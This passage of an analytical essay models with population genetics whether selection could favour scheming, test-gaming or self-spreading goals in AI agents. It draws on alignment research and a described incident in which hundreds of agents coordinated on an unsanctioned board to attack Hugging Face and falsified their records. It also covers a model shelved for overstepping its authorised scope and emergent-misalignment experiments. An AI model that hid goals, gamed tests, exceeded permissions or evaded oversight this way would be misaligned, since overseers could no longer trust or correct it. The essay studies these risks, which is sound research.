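| 18,600 (1%) | 100 | 99 | 19,000 |
| 186 (0.01%) | 10,000 | 9,999 | 186 |

The head count of 1.86 million is compatible with all of these values. Unequal success among the parents would lower N_e further. Anyone with access to the family trees could replace the assumptions with data by counting how many direct descendants each model uploaded in one period has a year later.

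Even then, the result would describe which models developers choose to build on, not deployment at any one company. The platform counts an unused experiment and a model running on thousands of servers as one model each. Its models also belong to many separate populations, because a model that recognises images doesn't compete with one that writes code.

### The versions Meta tested before Llama 4

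Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let companies test several private versions at once without having to publish them all. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Versions on the site's separate image leaderboard bring the total to 43.

If 27 scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 43 versions on a single leaderboard would raise this only to about 2.2. These figures are for measured scores, which are noisy because each version gets a limited number of votes. If noise accounts for half the variance, on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean is real.

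Choosing the best of 27 versions selects much more strongly than code review does, and it also affects traits that voters never judge directly. If the tendency to flatter has a correlation of 0.3 with the measured score, the winner's tendency to flatter will be on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean of the 27 versions. That is nearly as large as 0.65, the maximum shift possible with the earlier filter that had a retention rate of 0.7.

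Whether a quirk with little effect on votes survives depends mostly on luck. If one of the 27 versions has the quirk and the company releases only one version, the quirk has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of reaching every user. If that version is 10% more likely to be chosen than each of the others, the chance rises only to 4.1%. After the release, selection can't act again until developers build new versions, because only one version is left.

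If those new versions descend from the winner and are as varied as before, the shifts in flattery can add up across releases, even though N_e is 1 at each choice. The N_e|s| rule applies to a particular variant that has to survive repeated rounds. A tendency that varies by degree can keep shifting as long as developers supply new variation and voters reward the tendency. Concealment could build up in the same way, but only if versions that conceal more also score higher.

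## Whether scheming makes a variant more likely to be kept

Selection favors scheming if schemers leave more copies than variants that do the same work without a hidden goal. A filter can reject most variants and still leave the frequency of scheming unchanged, if it rejects schemers and other variants at the same rate. Merge rates and user ratings alone can't show whether schemers are favored, because nobody recorded which agents, if any, were scheming.

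### The sign of the selection coefficient

Suppose a scheming variant does exactly what an honest one would do whenever someone might check. Reviewers then keep both at the same rate, so the selection coefficient s for scheming is zero however strict the reviewers are. The scheming variant can still spread, but only by drift or because it has another trait that helps.

Hiding a goal probably has costs, though. Suppose the effort lowers a schemer's retention rate by a fraction k. The schemer also acts on its goal in a fraction a of its tasks, and reviewers catch and reject a fraction c of those. If an honest worker's retention rate is r, the schemer's is r(1 − k)(1 − ac), which gives

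s = (1 − k)(1 − ac) − 1 ≈ −(k + ac)

With assumed values of k = 0.01, a = 0.02 and c = 0.25, s is −0.015. If N_e is 10, N_e|s| is 0.15, and whether the schemer survives depends on chance. The formula assumes that reviewers reject only the item in which they catch the schemer, but a company that discovers a hidden goal would more likely withdraw the whole variant. In that case, if the variant does 200 tasks per generation, its probability of going undetected in all of them is (1 − ac)^200, or 37%, and s drops to −0.64.

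A schemer can have a positive s if it cheats and reviewers don't notice. But cheating doesn't require a hidden goal, so a fair comparison needs four variants. The retention rates below are invented.

| | Doesn't cheat | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden goal | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Hidden goal | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The cheating schemer has an s of 0.08 over the honest worker, but −0.015 compared with a cheat that has no hidden goal. Selection favours the cheating, and the hidden goal is a small burden. (For gaming every test it would otherwise fail, METR's benchmark data put a recent model's s somewhere between 0 and 0.51.)

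Scheming can still spread for a while if schemers cheat more often than other variants. Suppose 1% of variants are schemers, and 80% of schemers cheat but only 20% of the others do. Schemers then pass at an average rate of 0.638 and the others at 0.612, so scheming appears to have an s of 0.04. With perfect copying and no drift, the share of schemers doubles to about 2.1% in 30 generations. By then most of the other variants cheat too, and the hidden goal only makes schemers less likely to pass. After about 90 generations, the share is back at 1%. A company that measured s during the first ten generations would wrongly conclude that the hidden goal was an advantage. To avoid this, it would have to compare schemers with non-schemers that cheat equally often.

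Harris's result that evolution selects for deception as well as capability assumes that an AI's fitness is the sum of one part from usefulness and another from deceiving evaluators. It also assumes that both parts have upper limits, that some reachable designs approach both limits at once, and that every AI has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, which requires both parts to reach their limits.

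The proof doesn't involve long-term goals. Flattery, which user ratings favoured in GPT-4o, could supply the second part of fitness without scheming. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for persuading a reviewer, but agents can game objective tests too.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

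The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen uses what he calls the behavioral selection model to explain why selection may be unable to distinguish schemers from other systems. The model is a way to work out which "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices, would cause their own selection.

The model is a causal graph. Each node is an outcome that the AI's actions can influence, such as passing a test or getting a high reward, and arrows show which outcomes lead to others. One outcome is that the cognitive pattern choosing the AI's actions has influence in deployment. A pattern is fit if the actions it chooses during training make that outcome likely.

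Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges are mixtures of motives that happened to work in training, such as a habit of hard-coding answers to test cases combined with a habit of flattering the user. All three behave identically if each does whatever training rewards most.

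Selection then leaves their relative frequencies as they were:

odds after selection = odds before selection × (retention rate of schemers / retention rate of fitness-seekers)

If schemers and fitness-seekers are retained at equal rates, selection doesn't change their ratio. Fitness-seekers that were 20 times as likely as schemers to arise will still be 20 times as common after any number of rounds. The outcome then depends on prior likelihood, which so far rests on argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seekers more likely than schemers because their goals are simple, generalise well across training tasks, and don't require the extra step of working out that a good score would serve some other purpose. One argument for schemers is that nearly any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to score well, so there are many ways to become a schemer. Nobody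 has measured how much either consideration matters.

The motives matter after release, when they lead to different actions. According to Redwood Research, many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with something small, and separate instances don't share a goal, so one might report another to earn a reward. They are also easier to notice because, unlike schemers, they mostly can't wait for a better opportunity. Filters during deployment could therefore treat the three kinds differently, even if training could not.

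Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out important influences, including an AI's reflection on what it wants, which he thinks might be the main cause of its motives. The claim of equal fitness also assumes that training has a single best behaviour, but real systems may fall short of that behaviour in different ways. He expects motives to keep changing during deployment through something like human culture as AI systems get better at remembering and communicating.

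### Goals that copy themselves

A goal can spread even if it doesn't help the agents that have it pass any filter. An agent may write the goal into shared memory, code or messages, where later agents pick it up. The goal then raises the number of copies an agent leaves without changing the agent's retention rate.

Redwood Research argues that ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread this way, because each recruit adds labour towards achieving them. It also thinks this takes less skill than scheming from the start. A model that already schemes in training has to go unnoticed through most of its training and audits, whereas auditors may never create the rare situations in which a goal appears only after release. For example, an agent might become ambitious only when it receives an unusually ambitious task in the real world. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such a goal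 "might only need to arise once".

Whether once is enough depends on R, the average number of new holders each holder creates. If k later agents read what a holder leaves behind, and each takes up the goal with probability f, then R = kf. The goal can spread widely only if R is above 1, which is the earlier condition f(1 + s) > 1 with k in place of 1 + s. At the rates Das and colleagues measured, each holder would need more than 1.7 readers on average for an explicitly stated goal, or 5.6 if the first agent's prompt described only values. A busy memory bank could easily have that many readers. But the experiments measured whether the next agent acted on the goal, and an agent that acts on a goal doesn't necessarily pass it on.

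Chance also matters when there is only one holder. If the number of new holders follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, a goal that arises once dies out 82% of the time at R = 1.1 and 42% of the time at R = 1.5. An agent that plans its recruitment could do better, since it can choose its moment and try again.

Anthropic (2026) considers the possibility in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's main reason for not worrying is that the model isn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out stealthily, so people would notice fairly quickly. Redwood Research largely agrees. It also considers the AI systems of the time too unreliable, and expects that any goals they spread without planning to would be either unserious or easy to notice. But it criticizes Anthropic for not returning to the subject in its overall assessment of risk.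 It found no discussion of spread during deployment in the corresponding reports from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta.

Redwood Research examines two other arguments for low risk. One is that earlier deployments showed no attempts of this kind, so the next, slightly better model probably won't make any either. This is reasonable if the deployments are similar, but growing capability is what would make spreading possible. The other argument is that an agent doesn't plan when to acquire a new goal, so most attempts should come at bad moments, and the company would catch them. Redwood Research replies that agents without a good opportunity might not try. If that is right, the attempts a company catches are a biased sample, and a low number of them is weak evidence about R.

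### Estimating a rate of spread from timestamps

If the number of holders grows from I₁ at time t₁ to I₂ at time t₂, the growth rate is

g = ln(I₂/I₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. If holders typically pass the goal on T hours after acquiring it, R is e^(gT).

Public counts exist for one large case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined the attack.

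Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. Growth from one agent to 53 in the first three hours gives a g of 1.3 per hour, or a doubling time of about half an hour. Growth from 53 to 76 in the next three hours gives a g of 0.12 per hour, or a doubling time of 5.8 hours. These two estimates for the same board on the same night differ by a factor of eleven. The later rise to 1,200 is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI launched more groups of agents on July 10 and 11.

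The number of agents with the goal can grow even if they don't influence one another, as it would if every agent had the same chance per hour of finding the board by itself. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator can divide the number of agents that join in each hour by the number that could have joined but hadn't yet. Suppose this rate is 0.5% when ten agents hold the goal. If it rises to 5% when 100 do, the goal seems to spread from agent to agent. If it stays at 0.5%, the agents are probably finding it independently.

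This calculation requires knowing when each agent started, first saw the messages, first acted on them and stopped. METR reconstructed these times for the agents in its data but warns that they may contain small errors. A common cause could still make the rate rise, for example if one agent's discovery suddenly made the project more attractive to all of them. The cleanest test would be to hide the messages from a random half of the agents.

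### What spread in the Hugging Face incident

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. That is at least 480 agents, so no more than about 220 of the other 670 or so took part, and some of those 670 may never have been active during the attack. The overall share of agents on the board that joined, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, is therefore not the chance that an agent joined once it had the opportunity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, so participants were only a few percent of all agents, but most of the others never used the board.

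The high participation rate doesn't show that agents had acquired a new goal. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they wanted to pass anyway. METR had AI classifiers label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers labeled 97 as interested in how the benchmark scored them and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, but they suggest that a joint project spread among agents that already had a reason to join. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model, so there was also little variation to select from.

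The incident offers some evidence about inheritance. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system where agents left messages, which erased an earlier board. Agents were communicating again by July 8, less than a day after the new runs began. The tendency to communicate therefore didn't depend on inherited messages, and deleting them couldn't remove it. Other habits did pass from agent to agent. At least 19 agents adopted a way of signing their messages to prove who had sent them, and a later group that found the board copied the practice.

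The counts can't give a selection coefficient for scheming, because no filter determined which agents were copied. Many of the runs, including all the main coordinators of the attack, ended together on July 12, apparently because something external stopped them. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, where OpenAI says agents had been using such boards since May. Selection during training could have favoured the behaviour, but these data can't show whether it did.

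### How often agents deceive

METR also looked for agents that falsified their own records and found clear evidence in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Under an earlier, looser definition, the figure was about 50%. The 96 cases aren't independent, since agents shared the technique on the board, and OpenAI had assembled most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. The 7% therefore describes this incident and isn't a general rate for deployed agents. METR's analysis also relied heavily on AI agents whose work it found unreliable.

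The agents mostly meant to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical worst case was a malicious code change with a misleading description. This behaviour is closer to fitness-seeking than to scheming, because the agents were trying to pass their current task.

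Falsifying records didn't help the agents pass. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and several agents seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting with concealment. The selection coefficient of falsifying records was zero or negative in this environment, yet the behaviour was common. A company therefore needs to measure both how often agents deceive and whether deception helps them survive.

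According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview didn't sabotage research tasks on its own initiative. The results differed significantly when the model had to continue a run already in progress. Tests that start fresh measure μ, the rate at which a trait appears in copies whose parents lacked it, while tests that continue an existing run come closer to measuring f. A model with a μ near zero can therefore still pass on whatever an earlier agent began.

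If n independent tests find no deception, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such tests, it could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 deceptive sessions per million.

### Release decisions as a filter

The decision to release a model affects every copy of it at once. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company selected against a model with visible misbehaviour. A single decision isn't enough to estimate the selection coefficient s, but an example with invented numbers shows which traits such a filter favours.

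| Candidate model | Share of candidates | Chance of passing | Share of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within its scope | 70% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Oversteps openly | 25% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Oversteps, but not in tests | 5% | 80% | 5.2% |

The model that behaves well only in tests has an s of 7 compared with the one that oversteps openly, but −0.2 compared with the one that stays within its scope. Its share barely changes. Variants that only look safe would also need an advantage over safe ones to take over, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* predicts they will.

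How the company treats rejected models may matter more than the rejection. Suppose it retrains every candidate it rejected for overstepping openly. Retraining stops the overstepping in 80% of them, but the other 20% learn to behave only in tests. After the retrained models go through the same filter, models that hide their overstepping make up about 8% of all released models. Most of the increase in their share comes from the second term of the Price equation, the change between parent and copy, because retraining taught more models to hide their overstepping.

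Tests can also miss a trait that no model is deliberately hiding. After cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. A release decision also applies only to the model as it is on that day, so Redwood Research wants risk assessments to consider whether a model's motives will remain stable throughout deployment.

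### Breeding or natural selection

Hendrycks expects the overall direction of selection to be bad. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition will weaken human safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development. These effects can reinforce each other, since selfish AIs are more likely to take control from people, which allows more selfishness. He acknowledges that global coordination could prevent this by reducing competition.

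*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a human. So does one that helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. Traits like these could easily have a positive s, because customers pay for them openly. Scheming requires a hidden goal, so evidence that selection favours selfishness in this sense isn't evidence that it favours scheming.

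In reply, Boudry and Friederich make a comparison with dog breeding, which depends on who controls reproduction. Biologists use the same criterion to distinguish domesticated animals from wild or feral ones. Companies, customers and regulators share this control, and all of them mostly want obedient AI systems. Competition doesn't change this if buyers care about safety. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Even hostile governments have no use for an AI that might turn against them.

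In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds to objections from the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They point out that when anyone can copy and modify a model, no central breeder exists. Boudry replies that many independent breeders are still breeders, and that thousands of farmers produced the old crop varieties without a common plan. The scientists also argue that breeders usually select for traits like fur colour, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could erode the developers' control. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

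Boudry also claims that deception currently has negative fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case, and Anthropic reports that its production models now show less of a kind of biased reasoning that one of its models displayed in an incident. But developers had noticed these traits. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can make s strongly negative for deception it detects, but has no direct influence on the rest.

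Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control over something that evolves selects for the ability to get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that reproduce without human control, but expects defenders to keep up, as they have with computer viruses. A release filter could also select for evasion if the next generation of models were derived from those that slipped through.

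Memory entries that agents write and copy without review are more like house cats than dogs. Boudry calls house cats only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. The domestication argument applies to these entries only to the extent that people read, delete and replace what the agents pass on.

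## How much selection it takes to produce strategic behaviour

Selection can amplify a behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, making it common, or assemble a behaviour that the model can't yet produce. Assembly requires finding and keeping several new parts, so a selection coefficient large enough for amplification can be far too small for assembly. We therefore can't conclude much from an estimate of s until we know which of the two scheming would require.

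### Amplifying an existing behaviour

With perfect copying, the odds of finding a trait grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation. A trait with frequency p starts at odds of p/(1 − p) and makes up half the population when the odds reach 1. The number of generations this takes is

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(1 + s)

A trait that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 reaches one half in about 189 generations at s = 0.05 and about 27 at s = 0.4. The starting frequency matters much less than s. At s = 0.05, a trait that starts at one in 100 needs 94 generations, and one that starts at one in a million needs 283.

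Copying errors slow the rise and can stop it. A trait that satisfies f(1 + s) > 1 levels off at p* = (f(1 + s) − 1)/s, so it reaches one half only if p* is larger than that. The distance between 1/p and 1/p* shrinks by a factor of f(1 + s) each generation, which gives

t = ln[(1/p − 1/p*) / (2 − 1/p*)] / ln[f(1 + s)]

The table shows the calculated number of generations from one in 10,000 to one half.

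| s | f = 1 | f = 0.99 | f = 0.95 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 926 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 0.05 | 189 | 246 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 0.1 | 97 | 110 | Levels off at 45% | Shrinks |
| 0.4 | 27 | 28 | 33 | 43 |

A copying error of 1% adds 57 generations at s = 0.05 but only one at s = 0.4. These times also leave out chance. If the trait starts in a single file out of 10,000, it will probably die out early, even at s = 0.05.

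### How many bits a filter can supply

Assembly requires selection to pick one of very many possible combinations. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, each of which rules out half the remaining possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two out of 16 offspring surviving, which narrows the possibilities by a factor of eight, or 3 bits. Similarly, a filter that keeps a fraction r of items supplies at most log₂(1/r) bits per generation, or about 0.5 bits at r = 0.71.

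Singling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. At 0.49 bits per generation, this requires at least 27 generations. The amplification formula gives the same figure at s = 0.4 because that is close to 0.41, the highest s a filter with r = 0.71 can produce. A behaviour that takes 1,000 bits to specify would need about 2,000 generations, even if every rejection depended on that behaviour.

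The idea goes back to Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Kimura found that this information accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the loss of fitness involved in replacing one version of a gene with a better one. From this he estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts how David MacKay later used information theory to show that recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up the gain.

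Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They compare the outcomes a population would reach with selection to those it would reach by drift and mutation alone, and express the difference in bits. For a population without recombination, the gain per generation is at most

N × C, where C = Σ x ŵ log₂ ŵ

x is the frequency of each variant and ŵ its relative fitness. If a filter's decisions depend entirely on the inherited variant, each survivor has a relative fitness of 1/r, and C is log₂(1/r). The general limit is therefore N times the older limit, or about 49 bits per generation for 100 files at r = 0.71.

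The older limit ignores drift and applies when selection is very strong. Such strong selection forces the population along a particular path, and much of its effect is on the path rather than the final outcome. Weak selection only biases changes that drift is already producing, so it gains more information per unit of C.

A real filter provides far less than 49 bits for a single trait, because most of its rejections have nothing to do with that trait. When selection is weak, C is approximately the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. If half the files carry a trait with s = 0.05, C is about 0.0004, so 100 files gain at most 0.04 bits per generation. The eventual gain is also small. Hledík and colleagues derive a formula for it from the probability of fixation. By this formula, a new line with s = 0.1 in one of 100 files yields 0.53 bits on average by the time it has spread to every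 file or disappeared. With s = 0.01, it yields 0.009 bits.

### Keeping what selection has gained

Copying errors keep undoing earlier selection, so a population can maintain only a limited amount of information. Suppose an instruction has two versions, one with an advantage s. If errors are rare and equally likely in both directions, the favoured version prevails for a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−2N_e·s)) of the time.

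| N_e·s | Share of time the favoured version prevails | Information maintained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.98 bits |

Selection can maintain at most one bit of information about this instruction because it has only two versions. When N_e·s is far below 1, selection maintains almost none.

Selection can shift a trait that depends on many parts even when it acts only weakly on each one. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic sites and an N·s of 0.4 at each site. Selection maintained 0.088 bits of information per site but 88 bits overall, enough to move the trait far from its neutral average. A disposition that depends on a thousand small choices of wording could therefore respond to selection even if drift almost entirely determines which wording persists in each case.

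That simulation relied on free recombination. Instruction files recombine when teams take lines from several files, but not when they copy whole files. Without recombination, a population can maintain only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, where μ is the error rate per part. For 1,000 files and an error rate of 2% per instruction, this is a few hundred bits. The limits are much looser with recombination, which probably explains why the simulations did not support Yudkowsky's complexity bound. In Wei Dai's simulation, the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, and Hledík and colleagues' formula has the same dependence when mutations are frequent.

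### When the parts are useless on their own

The information limit doesn't account for whether each step towards a behaviour is an improvement. If a trait helps only once all its parts are present, a population has to pass through intermediate forms that are no better than the original, or worse. Biologists call this crossing a fitness valley. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculate how long it takes.

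Suppose a trait has two parts, and the first has no effect on copying by itself. Most files that gain the first part soon leave no descendants. But about one lineage in T survives for T generations, by which time it has roughly T files and has made about T² copies in total. Each copy has a probability μ of gaining the second part, and the complete trait then has a probability of about s of escaping early loss. (This is half the value from Kimura's formula because the model treats births and deaths differently.) The lineage is likely to succeed once T² reaches 1/(μs). Its chance of lasting that long is 1/T, which is √(μs).

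If the first part lowers the number of copies by a fraction δ, its lineages rarely grow beyond 1/δ files. When δ is much larger than 2√(μs), the probability of success drops to μs/δ. For a trait with three parts, the same calculation applies twice, and the second time the success probability of the two-part stage replaces s.

Scheming might need three traits: a lasting goal, a habit of concealment, and memory between sessions. If a model starts with none of them, gaining a lasting goal without concealment gets the agent caught, and gaining concealment without a goal wastes effort. This example assumes that 1,000 teams copy files at random and that the traits must arrive in a fixed order. Each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining the next trait, and the complete set has a selection coefficient (s) of 0.1.

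| Parts needed and effect of the incomplete trait | Expected generations | Time if teams copy daily |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 100 | 3 months |
| Two parts, the first neutral | 3,400 | 9 years |
| Three parts, the first two neutral | 13,000 | 36 years |
| Three parts, each intermediate costing 1% | 1.1 million | 3,000 years |
| Three parts, each intermediate costing 5% | 25 million | 69,000 years |

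In the third row, the first part most often spreads to every file by drift before the other two arrive. If the parts can arrive in any order and every intermediate lowers fitness by 5%, there are six routes, and the wait falls to about 4 million generations.

One of the main findings of Weissman and colleagues is that large populations cross valleys much faster if the intermediates are close to neutral. With 100,000 files instead of 1,000, the two-part trait in the second row would take roughly 130 generations. Needing several parts is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because the fitness disadvantage of the intermediates is what makes the valley hard to cross.

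How strongly selection acts against an incomplete schemer depends partly on how a company reviews its agents' work. In a computational model, *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* finds that populations cross fitness valleys more easily when genetically identical individuals differ in fitness for several generations, because this weakens selection against the intermediates. Lenient reviewers on a project might similarly weaken selection against an incomplete schemer, which could give it time to gain another part it needs for scheming.

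Recombination can help a population cross a fitness valley by bringing together parts from different files, or hinder it by separating them (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010, *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*). A population may also take an easier route to higher fitness. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) calculates how often a population crosses a valley when an immediately useful mutation is also available. For a coding agent, that mutation might be skipping a troublesome test, which requires no lasting goal.

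### What designers and training already supply

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that selection contributes very little to the complex features of companies. People design changes that take thousands of bits to specify, and bankruptcy then adds a few bits by removing some of the companies that adopted them. Similarly, engineers build AI agents' memory systems, and training gives the agents the ability to plan and to write misleading text. Selection through user ratings or code review therefore doesn't have to assemble these abilities from random changes.

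This weakens the idea that small filters build a schemer from nothing, but it also means they may not have to. A single step of selection can be enough, as in the earlier example of a self-replicating machine that loses the circuit limiting its copying. The reader who gave that example also imagined space colonists who use up shared resources as they spread. These colonists might be very rare at first and never become more complex, yet eventually dominate the frontier of settlement.

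Another reader pointed out that an ability can arise as a side effect of something else that evolved. Most people have the capacity for higher mathematics, although nobody's ancestors survived by doing it. Strategic deception could likewise be a side effect of training a model to plan and to understand people. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified their own records although this didn't help them pass, so selection for that behaviour is a poor explanation for it.

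The number of bits that selection supplies doesn't limit the complexity of the behaviour it produces either. A commenter on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* imagined a program that grows mostly through random changes and automatic copying, with a programmer correcting a bit only occasionally. Nearly all of the finished code could serve a purpose, even though the programmer chose very little of it. Similarly, one sentence in an instruction file can switch on a behaviour that depends on billions of trained weights.

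This shortens the path considerably for the three-part schemer. If the company provides memory and the model can already conceal things, only the lasting goal is missing. The expected wait then drops to the 100 generations in the table's first row, provided the complete trait has an s of 0.1. But the sign of s for scheming is uncertain, and a negative s would stop the process however many parts the trait needs.

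### How easily a misaligned persona appears

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in many areas. Research on this effect gives the best evidence of how close a language model is to broadly bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original 2025 result by Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code produced misaligned answers in 20% of samples from eight selected questions and 6% from a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course.

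Other experiments use similar amounts of data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 3,000 examples of risky financial advice in the first phase of one setup. Training may not be necessary. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran identical answers through an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in the model's internal activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

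Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding them to the unmodified model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning amplified something the model already had. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it didn't cleanly isolate the broad effect. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code, insecure examples led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions to 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the original finding.

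In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such structures in four openly available models. They identified internal features that fine-tuning strengthened, including some related to deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

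Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between misaligned models. If they are right, a bad habit learned on one task spreads mainly to similar tasks, and amplifying it would not necessarily turn the model into a full schemer.

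Models' behaviour doesn't always match their self-descriptions either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Those that described themselves as aligned may have been concealing their misalignment, but fine-tuning could equally have changed what they do without changing how they describe themselves.

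These experiments all concern misalignment that shows openly in a model's answers, whereas scheming requires hiding it. They also train models directly on bad examples, which is much stronger selection pressure than a reviewer occasionally letting one through. The results support the view that selection can amplify broad misbehaviour, but they don't show how often an unmodified model produces a hidden, lasting goal.

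Nadaf's unmodified model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At s = 0.05, a trait that common would spread to half the population in 100 generations. The uncertainty is larger than this because the attempts covered only eight questions.

### One pipeline, with low, middle and high assumptions

Suppose 1,000 projects copy instruction files from a shared library. A line in one of these files could lead the agent to pursue an unwanted goal and hide it, using abilities the model already has. The library accepts 71% of submitted files. That figure is taken from the merge rate Ehsani and colleagues measured for agents' pull requests, and the other inputs are assumptions.

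| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient, s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Copying fidelity, f | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Effective population size, N_e | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a copy gains the line anew, μ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Length of a generation | 13 weeks | 1 week | 1 day |

In the middle case, the line's net growth while it is rare is f(1 + s) − 1, or 0.078 per generation. Multiplying this by N_e gives 7.8, so selection outweighs drift. But each new appearance has only about a 1.5% chance of lasting, from Kimura's formula with N = 1,000 and net growth in place of s. The line appears anew in one file every ten weeks, so the wait for an appearance that lasts is about 646 weeks. The line then takes another 96 weeks to reach half of all files, for a total of about 14 years.

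| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net growth per generation | −0.091 | 0.078 | 0.386 |
| N_e × net growth | −0.9 | 7.8 | 386 |
| Chance that one appearance lasts | Close to zero | 1.5% | 54% |
| Generations until one lasts | None does | 646 | 2 |
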